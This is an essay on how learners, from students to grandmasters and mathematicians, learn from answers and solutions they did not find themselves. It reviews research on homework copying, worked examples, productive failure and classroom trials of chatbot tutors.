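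After seeing the moves, the grandmaster explained why the pawn mattered, and then solved two of the four new puzzles on the concept, having solved none before. But nobody has given the concept a satisfactory name, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what its examples have in common. By Avigad's standard, the player partly understood the concept, because they could use it in some new positions but could not summarize it.

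Another concept, giving up a pawn to gain space, did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra pawn.

Some answers scored as wrong also had good reasons behind them. In one position AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that Black could keep playing at no risk and hope for a mistake, and called forcing the draw "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero had trained against itself, so its training did not favor draws that are hard for a human opponent to find. The scoring therefore measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as understanding chess.

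### How close the concepts are to human ones

A strong chess program can have many concepts in common with people even if it has never seen a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human concepts from the trained network, and that these concepts appeared around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment may have been able to learn from examples alone because they already had so many concepts in common with AlphaZero.

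Later work on a different program suggests that the overlap may shrink as the program gets closer to choosing a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to detect six concepts, including control of the centre, from the numbers in its layers. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80% to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts, but by layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

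They also tested the network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorized openings are useless. Detection got worse, which they took as evidence that the network relied on familiar patterns rather than abstract concepts. They describe the drop as 10% to 20%, but several of their results show a smaller one. With their best method, accuracy in detecting control of the centre fell only from 77% to 73%.

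Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", which is a stronger conclusion than these results support. A concept that is hard to detect in a late layer may still have influenced the decision earlier, or the layer may store it in a form the method misses. AlphaZero also doesn't show the same decline. In Schut and colleagues' earlier version, the strategic concepts from the same collection of puzzles could be detected with about 90% accuracy even in the late layers, though the two studies measured accuracy differently. So the distance from human concepts seems to depend on the program and the method, not only on playing strength.

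### When a correct answer has no short explanation

Olle Häggström compared chess and mathematics long before the AI results of 2026. In *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess* (2007), he used thought experiments about computer "oracles" to question the view that mathematics is purely a search for objective truth. According to a reader's summary, *on platonic existence of numbers* (2008), he believes that numbers exist independently of people, but that human ways of understanding will always have a role in mathematics however advanced machines become. This is compatible with his recent warning about mathematicians' jobs, because a role in understanding mathematics need not be paid.

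A tablebase is a real oracle for a small part of chess, so it can help show when a short explanation exists. Most conceivable tables don't have one. A table with N yes-or-no entries can be filled in 2ᴺ ways, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ descriptions are more than 20 binary digits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in a million has such a description, let alone one short enough for a person to learn.

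Chess tables are not random, however. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards fit on a few pages and together determine every entry, so in one sense they are a short and complete explanation of the whole table. They don't help a player, because applying them to a single position may require going through millions of others. An explanation that people can use has to be quick to apply as well as short.

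Some correct play may have no explanation of that kind. The longest forced win in one six-piece ending, with a rook and knight against two knights, takes 262 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought grandmasters understood these moves no better than beginners, and wrote, "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." *Can we solve chess one day* compares Thompson's tables to the mathematician Paul Erdős's imaginary Book, in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem. It makes the comparison because the tables give the shortest win as well as the result. But mathematicians want the proofs in the Book to be illuminating, and the shortest win can be the hardest to follow.

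Nunn accepted a method that is longer than necessary and has exceptions, such as positions in which the rook can force stalemate. An explanation of a proof can also leave awkward cases to a computer, although the proof itself can't have exceptions. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof similarly relies on Lean for thirteen hypotheses. Such a guide can teach the main idea if the parts left to the computer are routine. If those parts contain the difficulty, the reader, like Roycroft, has answers that are known to be correct but doesn't have a plan.

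It may be impossible to know in advance which of these situations a new proof will present. No general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A long text is also weak evidence that a short one doesn't exist, as the quick shortening of the Riemann proof showed. Similarly, Roycroft's failure doesn't prove that two bishops against a knight has no plan a person could learn, since another expert might divide the ending into stages he missed.

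## Answers at the back of the textbook

Mathematics textbooks have long given students something like a tablebase, because the correct answers are printed at the back and a reader can turn to them at any moment. Authors disagree about how much to print at the back. Psychologists have found in tests that it matters whether a student sees an answer before or after trying the question.

### How much to print

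School and calculus textbooks commonly list only final answers, often just for the odd-numbered exercises, which leaves teachers the even-numbered ones to set as homework. A student who integrates x cos x and gets x sin x − cos x can see at the back that the answer is x sin x + cos x, but she still has to find her mistake herself.

A list of final answers is useless for exercises that ask for a proof, because the question already states the conclusion. The author has to print either an argument or nothing. Some authors print nothing because they want students to discover methods for themselves instead of applying ones they have already been taught.

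George Pólya and Gábor Szegő put full solutions in a separate part of their *Problems and Theorems in Analysis* (1925). Their preface, quoted in MacTutor's *Pólya and Szegö*, gives the book's chief aim as accustoming advanced students to "the ways and means of independent thought and research". It is also the source of the saying that an idea is a trick if one can use it only once and a method if one can use it more than once. According to a review for the Mathematical Association of America, the solutions are very brief, and nearly every problem belongs to a sequence exploring the consequences of one idea. A reader who gives up on one problem and looks up the solution can therefore still use the idea on the next.

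László Lovász put hints between the problems and the solutions in his *Combinatorial Problems and Exercises*. The American Mathematical Society, which publishes the book, says that solving problems is the most effective way to learn the techniques of combinatorics. Each hint gives the main idea of the proof but leaves the reader to practise the technique by completing it. Most hints are a single sentence, according to a review for the Mathematical Association of America.

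A one-sentence hint can leave the reader much of a proof to work out. One classic problem is to prove that among any 11 of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, one divides another. A hint might be to write each number as an odd number times a power of 2. The reader still has to notice that there are only ten odd numbers up to 20, so two of the 11 chosen numbers must have the same odd part, as 6 = 3 × 2 and 12 = 3 × 4 do. The smaller then divides the larger, because the larger is the smaller times a power of 2. The full solution gives the reader all of these steps at once.

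### The Moore method

The topologist R. L. Moore, who taught at the University of Texas from 1920 to 1969, went much further than leaving out solutions. His maxim was "That student is taught the best who is told the least." He gave his students definitions and theorems to prove, and forbade them to look up proofs or discuss them with one another. In class, a student presented a proof at the blackboard while the others looked for gaps. Students still working on the theorem sometimes left the room to avoid hearing it.

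Moore supervised 50 doctoral students, three of whom became presidents of the American Mathematical Society. This record is poor evidence for his method, because he chose his students carefully and nobody knows how they would have done with a textbook. He turned away people who had already studied the subject elsewhere, and he refused to teach Black students.

The method is also slow, since a class that has to rediscover every proof can't cover much. Mary Ellen Rudin, one of Moore's most successful students, later said she had finished her doctorate knowing no algebra and felt cheated. She could prove new theorems in her own area but had learned little of what other mathematicians already knew. A mathematician trained this way would be badly prepared to read the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has steps in 12 fields.

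### Before or after trying

Better evidence about early answers comes from experiments on programmed instruction, a style of teaching popular in the 1960s. A programmed lesson consists of small steps, each with a question and its answer, so that students can correct themselves. Designers had to decide whether to hide each answer until the student had responded.

In 1971 Richard Anderson, Raymond Kulhavy and Thomas Andre found that answers helped learners less when they could look at them before responding. They tested this again in *Conditions under which feedback facilitates learning from programmed lessons* (1972), with 119 college students who took a computer-based introduction to population genetics. Students who saw each answer after responding did significantly better on the final test than students who saw it before. But there was no significant difference between getting answers to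 all the questions and getting none, so the experiment is stronger evidence against showing answers early than for showing them late.

In a 1977 review, Kulhavy called the problem "presearch availability", meaning that learners can find an answer before searching their memory for it. Bangert-Drowns et al., who had earlier called it "peekability", measured its effect in a 1991 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. They collected 58 effect sizes from 40 reports on feedback, which in most of these studies meant telling learners whether an answer was right or what the right answer was. On average, feedback raised test scores by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it helped less in studies that let learners find the answers first.

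That comparison is weaker evidence than the original experiments, because studies that hid the answers may have differed from the others in many ways. But its result is consistent with theirs, and it shows that the problem extends beyond one laboratory or lesson. The meta-analysis also supports printing answers in some form, because students gained more from seeing the correct answer than from learning only whether their own was right.

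*Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) describes Bangert-Drowns and colleagues' explanation of how learners use feedback. When a learner is asked a question, she searches through what she knows and arrives at a response, with some degree of confidence in it. When she then sees the answer, she compares it with what she expected, and a confident mistake gives her a reason to work out what went wrong. If she sees the answer before attempting the question, it replaces her attempt, and she has no response of her own to compare it with.

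Two students are given the problem about 11 numbers. One tries it for half an hour. She notices that none of the ten numbers from 11 to 20 divides another, so at least 11 numbers are needed. She tries grouping each number with its double, but 4 then belongs with both 2 and 8. When she reads in the solution that every number is an odd number times a power of 2, she sees that her groups should have been whole chains, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The other student reads the solution immediately and agrees with every line, but he doesn't know what difficulty the odd numbers remove.

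As a test, both students could try to prove without help that any 15 numbers chosen from 1 to 21 include two whose ratio is 3 or 9. Fourteen of the numbers from 1 to 21 are not multiples of 3, so the same argument works with powers of 3. The student who knows why the chains mattered has a better chance of seeing this, although the other may see it too if he studies the solution closely.

Specialists reading an AI proof are often in the position of the student who tried the problem before seeing the answer. People who had spent years on the equations of fluid flow recognized the plan of the Navier–Stokes proofs and knew which obstacles had stopped their own attempts. Newcomers to the field will have the answer before they have tried the problem. Nobody has tested whether the results from programmed lessons carry over to research, but if they do, newcomers will learn less from the same proof.

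Looking at the answer before trying the problem does the damage, but a quick answer after a mistake can be useful. Shute describes an experiment by Corbett and Anderson in which a computer tutor interrupted some students as soon as they made an error and required them to correct it. These students finished fastest and did as well on later tests as students who chose when to get feedback or correct their errors. But feedback can fail for other reasons. In a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, which covered many kinds of task, more than a third of 607 effect sizes were negative, meaning that in those cases the people who got feedback performed worse.

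The lessons in the early experiments were also short, and most students could answer the questions. A student may be unable to find a hard proof however long she tries, and studying a worked example could then be a better use of her time.

### Copied homework at MIT

The experiments controlled what students saw. Outside the laboratory, students decide when to look at the answers, and those who look early may differ from the rest in other ways.

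*Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* (Palazzo, Lee and colleagues, 2010) examined physics homework that MIT students submitted through an online system. The system recorded when a student opened a problem and when she had entered all the correct answers. If the time between the two was shorter than an average student needed to read the problem and type, the researchers counted the answer as copied. Palazzo (2006) had developed the method in a master's thesis on three successive mechanics classes.

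Most students copied less than 10% of their problems, but some copied more than 30%. Copying correlated with a fall of two standard deviations over the semester in students' relative scores on exam problems that, like the copied ones, required an algebraic answer. If scores follow a bell curve, that fall would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 2%. The students who copied most were about three times as likely as the others to fail the course.

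In the MIT data, several measures of students' ability in mathematics and physics at the start of the course had little or no correlation with copying. This largely answers the objection that weaker students copy more and would have done badly anyway. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) later estimated that students copied about 12% of their first attempts at physics homework on average, whatever their ability, although the version of the model that produced this figure did not account separately for guessing.

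Lee also argued that copying caused the decline. Copying did not correlate significantly with how much students learned about physics concepts, which the researchers measured with tests before and after the course. In MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, Lee says that the heavy copiers did learn the topics on which they didn't copy, so copying probably explains why they fell behind on the algebraic problems. This makes it unlikely that they had simply stopped caring about the course.

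But the study doesn't separate the harm of copying from the harm of not practising. Two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had finished about half of the week's problems, while heavy copiers had finished only about 15%. Palazzo and colleagues concluded that students copied because they had started late and run out of time. A student who left the same problems blank might have done just as badly on the exam. Either way she would have missed the practice, but copying would have hidden this from her teachers, and perhaps from her.

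Copying at MIT later fell from about 11% of online problems to less than 3%, and fewer students failed. The university had also changed much else, so these figures don't show whether copying causes failure. MIT News reports that the largest drop in copying came when the mechanics course replaced its lectures and recitations with a format called technology-enabled active learning, which gave students more personal contact with teachers and teaching assistants. Students might have learned more in the new format even if they had copied as much as before.

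*The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013), a study at the US Air Force Academy, did not find the same pattern. It reports that weaker students in introductory physics got a negative benefit from completing homework. Copying would explain this, so the researchers looked for a link between exam scores and the average time students spent on each problem, but found none. The data therefore gave no evidence that copying was the reason, though timing may be a poor way to catch copiers, since some students had copied solutions from the internet.

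### Homework that stopped predicting exam scores

Arnold Glass, a psychologist at Rutgers University, gave his students short online quizzes for homework and asked about the same facts in exams. He and Mengxue Kang compared the homework and exam scores of 2,433 students in 12 psychology courses over 11 years. The share of students who did worse on the exam than on the homework rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017.

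Glass suspected that students were using smartphones to look up answers. *You should guess answers to your homework before searching online*, in Science News for Students, reports that many students were getting top marks on the first quiz in a series, before he had taught the material. In the last two years of the study, he and Kang asked students how they did their homework. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reports that nearly 60% said in 2017 that they looked up the answers, and that these students were far more likely to do worse on the exam than on the homework. The question didn't distinguish between searching the web and opening the textbook.

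This measure is flawed because looking up answers raises homework scores even when it doesn't affect learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student would get 70% on the homework from memory and 75% on the exam. If she looks up the homework answers but learns just as much, her scores become 95% and 75%, and she now counts among the students who did worse on the exam than on the homework. The rise from 14% to 55% is therefore good evidence that homework scores had stopped measuring what students knew, but much weaker evidence that students had learned less.

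Rutgers also reported that the students whose exam scores fell behind their homework scores got exam grades half a letter to a full letter lower. This is closer to what we want to know, but the objection about weaker students is stronger here than at MIT, because Glass and Kang did not randomly assign students to look up answers or work from memory. Sean Kang, a learning scientist who was not involved in the study, suggested to Science News for Students that students may also have become overconfident, been more distracted or studied less. Glass said the link between looking up answers and doing worse on the exam was "not a huge effect".

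He advises students to commit to an answer before looking it up, which the experiments on programmed instruction support better than his own data do. He also concluded that teachers should stop giving closed-book exams, since everyone now always has information at hand. That may be sensible if a course aims to prepare people for work where they can look everything up. But it would also remove the only part of his courses that showed the homework scores were misleading.

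### An answer service in a finance course

Chegg, an online service, sells solutions to homework problems, often within 30 minutes of a student's request. Roshak, in *Technology Undermining Education*, followed 782 students through five years of a finance course whose weekly quiz questions often appeared there. When obviously wrong answers were posted on Chegg in 2019, the share of students submitting exactly those answers rose from under 1% to 25%. Even among high-scoring students, 15% copied blindly.

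Roshak used a change partway through 2018 to test whether Chegg affected learning. After the first midterm, the instructor began sending Chegg copyright notices that forced it to remove the quiz questions. On later exams, students who already had high scores did particularly well compared with the pattern in other years, but Roshak found no apparent effect on students below the average.

This design is better than comparing students who copy with students who don't, because the students did not choose when the answers disappeared, but it is still not an experiment. The instructor wrote new exams every year, so Roshak had to compare the spread of scores instead of the average. The evidence therefore shows that stronger students pulled ahead, but not whether the class as a whole learned more. Quiz scores didn't drop after the notices began, probably because somebody soon posted the questions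 again, so it isn't clear how much harder copying had become.

From 2020 the instructor also gave each student different numbers in the same quiz questions. Scores fell, mostly on introductory material, and quiz results predicted exam results better. A solution on Chegg still showed every step of the calculation, but many students couldn't repeat those steps with their own numbers.

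## Studying worked solutions compared with struggling first

A student learns little by copying an answer, but she may learn a lot by studying a full solution carefully. Many mathematicians still believe that nothing replaces solving problems oneself. Gowers (2026) argued this in May in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, after the model took less than two hours to produce a result he compared to a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD. He argued that people who solve hard problems gain insight into problem-solving itself, at least in their own area, that they don't get "if all you do is read other people's solutions". He also expects them to be better at solving problems with AI, as good programmers are better at getting AI to write code.

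In September he added a story about a problem he failed to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, and looked at the differences between successive cubes to see why none of them was itself a cube. Then he took the differences of those differences:

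0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125

1, 7, 19, 37, 61

6, 12, 18, 24

6, 6, 6

He found that nth powers always end this way, in a row of identical numbers equal to n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

Gowers warns that he is reconstructing the story from a few fragmentary memories of events half a century ago. He also can't know how well he would have understood the lessons if he had never tried the problem. Psychologists have run experiments comparing students who try a problem before being taught with students who don't, but these involve ordinary students and much shorter struggles.

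### How searching gets in the way of learning

The psychologist John Sweller argued that solving problems can get in the way of learning for beginners, although teachers have long assumed that students learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them. Montgomery College's *Cognitive Load, as Defined by John Sweller* (2025) explains that a student solving a problem in the usual way has to keep tracking the difference between what she has so far and what she needs to find. That effort can leave her too little attention to learn from what she is doing.

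Suppose a beginner has to solve a = ag + b for a. She needs a alone on one side and no a on the other. She might subtract b, which gives a − b = ag, and then divide by g, which gives (a − b)/g = a. Now a stands alone on the right, but there is still an a on the left, so she is no closer. She has to remember what she has tried, decide whether to go back, and look for another move. Eventually she may find the right one:

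a − ag = b

a(1 − g) = b

a = b/(1 − g).

She has the answer, but she spent most of her attention on the search and may not notice why this route worked. If she studies the three lines as a worked example, she can concentrate on the pattern, which is to collect the terms containing *a*, factor out *a* and divide.

Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested this idea in five experiments on algebra. They began by comparing students in Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look similar but need different methods. Sweller and Cooper took this as evidence that skill in algebra consists largely of recognizing many types of problem, much as chess masters recognize familiar positions.

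In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples while others solved the same kind of problem. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and the students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Matuschak, both groups in the last experiment of *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving* had equal study time. The students who studied examples took about half as long on the test and made a fifth as many errors.

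Studying worked solutions helped only on problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who had studied a = ag + b would do better on p = pq + r, but perhaps not on ap = aq + r, even though the same method solves it. So these students became fluent but gained little ability to adapt the method, and that ability is one of the better signs of understanding.

Later research confirmed that worked examples help. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies, from elementary school to university, and found an average effect size of 0.48. Correct examples on their own helped more than examples containing mistakes.

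The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes a typical study of this kind, in which one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while the other only solves problems. Neither group only reads, as the learner Gowers had in mind does. The evidence therefore favours replacing some problems with solutions, but not all of them.

The measured benefit of worked examples also depends on the comparison group. Students who solve problems with no help may waste time on mistakes that a teacher would have caught. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) gave their comparison group a computer tutor that offered hints. These students took longer on the instructional problems than students who studied worked examples, but the groups did not differ in constructing equations on later tests. Much of the benefit of worked examples in other studies may therefore have come from giving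 students help of some kind.

### Explaining the steps to oneself

Some students get much more out of a worked example than others. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked students to think aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved the most problems had explained the examples to themselves far more than the others. They worked out why a step followed and when it would apply, and they more often noticed when they hadn't understood something.

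In the algebra example, a student might explain to herself that subtracting ag puts every term containing a on one side, so that a can be factored out. She then has a reason to try the same move on ap = aq + r. She has found the plan behind the steps, which Hamami and Morris consider the essence of understanding a proof.

Chi's students decided for themselves how much to explain, so those who explained more may have differed in other ways. Experiments that prompt some learners to explain, but not others, avoid this problem. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results of Bisra and colleagues' meta-analysis of such experiments. Self-explanation had an average effect size of 0.79 when learners were studying a text, 0.48 when solving problems and 0.36 when studying worked examples.

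Barbieri and colleagues, however, found that worked examples with prompts to self-explain produced smaller gains than worked examples alone. They were comparing different studies, so the ones that used prompts may have taught harder material or tested it differently. But the prompts may also do harm, because a beginner who can barely follow a solution has to stop and write an explanation she can't yet give, which puts back some of the burden the example had removed.

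The two findings are compatible if a student's explanation matters more than being asked for one. A prompt printed beside an example doesn't guarantee that the student will explain anything well. Training people to explain is a different treatment from prompting them, and researchers have also tried it with mathematical proofs.

### Productive failure, step by step

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, designs lessons in which students are supposed to fail first. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment he published in 2012, with 133 students aged 14 and 15 at a public school in Singapore. None of them had studied the topic, standard deviation.

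One set of classes began with a problem about three footballers. Students were given a table of the goals each player had scored in every season for 20 years, and they had 40 minutes to invent, without guidance, a formula showing which player was the most consistent.

Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious ideas fail. Each player averages 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so neither the average nor the range separates them. Adding up the differences from the average gives zero for everyone, because the good seasons cancel the bad ones. A student might add up the changes from one season to the next, ignoring their direction. This gives 84 for the player called Arwen, 54 for Backhand and 91 for Right, so Backhand looks steadiest. But putting the same scores in a different order would change the totals without changing how spread out the scores are.

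Each group produced six solutions on average, and none discovered standard deviation. The teacher then compared their solutions and taught the correct method: take each season's difference from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. The results are about 2.6 for Arwen, 2.4 for Backhand and 3.4 for Right. A student whose differences had cancelled out can see why the formula squares them. The students then practised on three more problems.

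In the other classes, the same teacher first explained standard deviation with worked examples, and students solved a similar problem after each one. They then worked on the footballer problem and the same three practice problems. By then they had no reason to invent anything and used the formula.

On a test the next day, both groups could calculate a standard deviation equally well, but the students who had failed first were significantly better at explaining why the formula has the form it does and at adapting it to a topic they hadn't studied. Those who had generated more solutions also learned more, although the more able students may have had more ideas to begin with.

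In a 2021 meta-analysis, Kapur and Tanmay Sinha combined 166 comparisons of trying a problem before instruction with being taught first, covering more than 12,000 participants. Trying first had an average effect size of 0.36 on understanding and transfer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of those who were taught first. The effect on carrying out procedures was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. In Tech & Learning's *Productive Failure a Success in Education*, Sinha says that teaching first works just as well if students only need to compute a standard deviation, for example, but trying first seems to work much better if they need to know why the steps make sense.

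### Doubts about the comparisons

In the Singapore experiment, the two groups differed in more than the order of their lessons, because students who tried first also saw their teacher compare several wrong solutions with the right one. That discussion might have helped them even if somebody else had come up with the wrong solutions. Sinha and Kapur's results support this possibility, since the effect was larger in studies where the teaching built on students' attempts.

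About half of the 166 comparisons used a stricter design, assigning students at random and giving both groups the same activities in a different order. The advantage of trying first was somewhat smaller in these experiments, though the difference could be due to chance. But most of them were short and left out many features that Kapur considers essential, such as working in groups and discussing students' own solutions. They can therefore test the effect of the order, but they are a poor test of Kapur's method as a whole. The classroom studies test the whole method but don't show which part of it works.

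Sinha and Kapur also looked only at papers that cited one of a few key publications on productive failure, so they could have missed studies by researchers who don't draw on that work. They estimated the true effect at 0.87 after allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish only successful experiments. The method behind that estimate uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the better guide to an average lesson.

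Such problems also occur outside research on productive failure. In *Exploring the methodological quality of education intervention meta-analyses*, Pellegrini (2025) reviews 247 meta-analyses of teaching in schools and considers it likely that the field lacks transparent and reproducible methods. The averages of 0.48 for worked examples and 0.36 for productive failure do not show that worked examples are better, because the two figures come from different tests and different comparison groups.

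### How both can be right

Experiments on worked examples and on productive failure tested different things, although they seem to support opposite advice. Sweller and Cooper compared studying solutions with solving problems, and mainly measured how quickly and accurately students solved similar problems. Kapur compared two lessons that both included the solution, and found that trying first improved explanation and transfer. Students in his experiments never had to discover the method themselves. Kapur and Roll stress that the initial attempt is effective only when direct instruction follows it.

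Both lines of research indicate that beginners need to see a good solution, but they differ on whether beginners should try the problem first. The experiments on programmed instruction also favoured trying first.

Which method works better also depends on how much the student already knows. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reported experiments with trade apprentices in which worked examples helped beginners most, but solving problems became better practice as the apprentices gained experience. A 2003 review by Kalyuga, Sweller and others called this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows how to solve a = ag + b gains nothing from three lines of explanation, and checking them against what she knows takes up attention she could have spent on a harder problem.

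This can be reconciled with Kapur's finding that beginners gained from trying first, because his students were beginners only at standard deviation. They knew about averages and graphs and had an intuitive sense of what makes a player consistent, so they could judge their own formulas. Kapur and Roll recommend problems that let students make gradual progress without sudden insight or much calculation. A beginner rearranging an equation has less to judge her work by. If she makes a legal but unhelpful move, she can't tell from the page why it was unhelpful.

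Trying first therefore probably helps when a learner knows enough to produce an attempt and to see what is wrong with it. This would explain why children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when teachers taught them first. It also fits a later suggestion by Greg Ashman and colleagues that the advantage of trying first may shrink as material becomes more complex. No single experiment has tested this explanation across the whole range from young children to experts.

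Even Kapur and Roll, who advocate productive failure, advise teachers to use it for only three to five central ideas in a semester.

### From a school lesson to years of research

Most of these experiments lasted between a few hours and a few days, while a mathematician may work on one problem for years. Evidence from university courses covers a longer period but is weaker. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an article from ETH Zurich, describes a course in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so, and their success rate was 20% higher than the historical average of 55%. But these students had volunteered for the extra work, so, like the chess players who chose to analyse their losses, they may have been keener and would have done better anyway.

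At least one detailed account describes a researcher who worked hard on a problem and then read an AI's answer. The result that impressed Gowers in May concerned a question by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. Given k whole numbers, one can form every sum of h of them, allowing repeats. The number of different sums depends on the numbers chosen, and Nathanson asked how large those numbers must be to achieve every possible count. Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had spent a summer working out which counts are possible when k is large. His constructions showed that numbers exponentially large in k are enough.

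Some of Rajagopal's sets contained sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. If zero is also in the set, certain sums coincide, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and Rajagopal used these coincidences to control the count. ChatGPT found a way to get similar coincidences from smaller numbers. It took numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, chosen to have no accidental coincidences among their sums, and added 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃ and so on to the set. Each u still has a partner four times its size, but the pairs don't form a chain, so the numbers grow only like a power of k instead of quadrupling at each step.

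Rajagopal judged the proof almost certainly correct, and he could say what the new sets had in common with his own. The new sets keep about half as many of the useful relations, which is enough. He also replaced one ingredient of ChatGPT's proof with a more efficient construction from 1963. Explaining the idea and improving part of the proof are good evidence that he understood it. Gowers, a far more experienced mathematician, wrote that an earlier version would have been hard for him to read, because he would first have had to study Rajagopal's paper carefully.

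Rajagopal's months of work prepared him for the answer. But the AI had built on his paper, so he already knew its methods well. Another mathematician who had read that paper closely, without having struggled with the problem, might have understood the new proof just as well. From this case alone, we can't separate the benefit of struggling from that of knowing the background.

The classroom experiments also included a teacher who knew the solution and could connect it to what the students had tried. An AI proof can supply the solution, but a number theorist who reads it won't learn why her own approach failed unless she asks or works it out herself. A student also loses very little by failing for 40 minutes. Nobody has tested whether a year spent on a problem prepares a mathematician better than a month would, or whether she would learn more by spending the other eleven months reading.

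The experiments therefore support what Gowers says about his childhood better than they support his claim in May. They show that an unsuccessful attempt can help people understand a later explanation, but they mostly measured whether students understood a particular concept, so they don't show that solving hard problems gives an insight into problem-solving that reading can't. In Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, the results for the few lessons on general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment, slightly favoured teaching first. But Gowers limits his claim to a person's own area of expertise, and an insight that takes years to develop would hardly appear in a test the next day.

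The evidence suggests that mathematicians should be selective about which steps they try to prove before reading the solution. The Riemann proof draws on many fields, and a specialist in one of them could try to prove a key step in her own field before reading how Claude did it. In the other fields she is closer to a beginner, and she would probably learn more in the same time by studying a clear worked solution.

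Gowers thinks AI has made it harder to train beginning PhD students, because supervisors used to start them on a fairly gentle open problem and AI can now solve many of those. For learning, it shouldn't matter whether a problem is open. Gowers learned from the case of cubes even though Euler had settled it long before he was born. But Gowers didn't know it had been settled, and he had no quick way to get the proof. Kapur's students couldn't look up the formula during their 40 minutes either, so we can infer little from their results about how long people will struggle when they can get the solution at any time.

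## AI tutors and answer-giving chatbots in class

Students with a chatbot can get a full solution to almost any school problem in seconds, and an explanation of each step if they ask for one. Since 2023, researchers have tested how this affects learning in randomized trials. Some found losses of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and others found gains of about a quarter.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

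*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the students worked on practice problems. They then took an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised.

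The classes differed only in what students could use while practising. One group had their textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a chatbot that worked from teachers' notes on each problem's correct solution, the common mistakes and how to respond to them. Its instructions were to give hints and never the full solution.

One practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot would typically just solve it. The other chatbot had instructions to first ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would warn her that she hadn't yet put the equation in the form y = mx + c. Once she found the correct slope, 2/3, she could write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and simplify it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

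Adjusted for students' earlier grades, the average scores were roughly as follows:

| Group | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot with teachers' hints | 65% | 32% |

Students appeared to do well in practice with both chatbots, but neither chatbot improved their exam results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 survey of such trials, gives the effect sizes on the exam as −0.19 for the plain chatbot and −0.01 for the one with hints. Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the one with hints thought it had significantly improved their exam performance.

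The message students most often sent the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no evidence that students lost the most marks on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was worst, as would be expected if students did badly because the chatbot had taught them faulty methods.

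The researchers think students were simply copying, because the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. Students who were following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students with the hint-giving chatbot sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help.

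The two chatbots differed in whether they gave answers and in whether they had the correct solutions, so the comparison alone can't show which difference prevented the harm. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more, which also fits the older finding that learners gain less from an answer they can see before they try the question.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models would rarely get such problems wrong. But a more accurate chatbot is also a more reliable source to copy from. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a chatbot based on GPT-5 that already had the correct solution to every problem.

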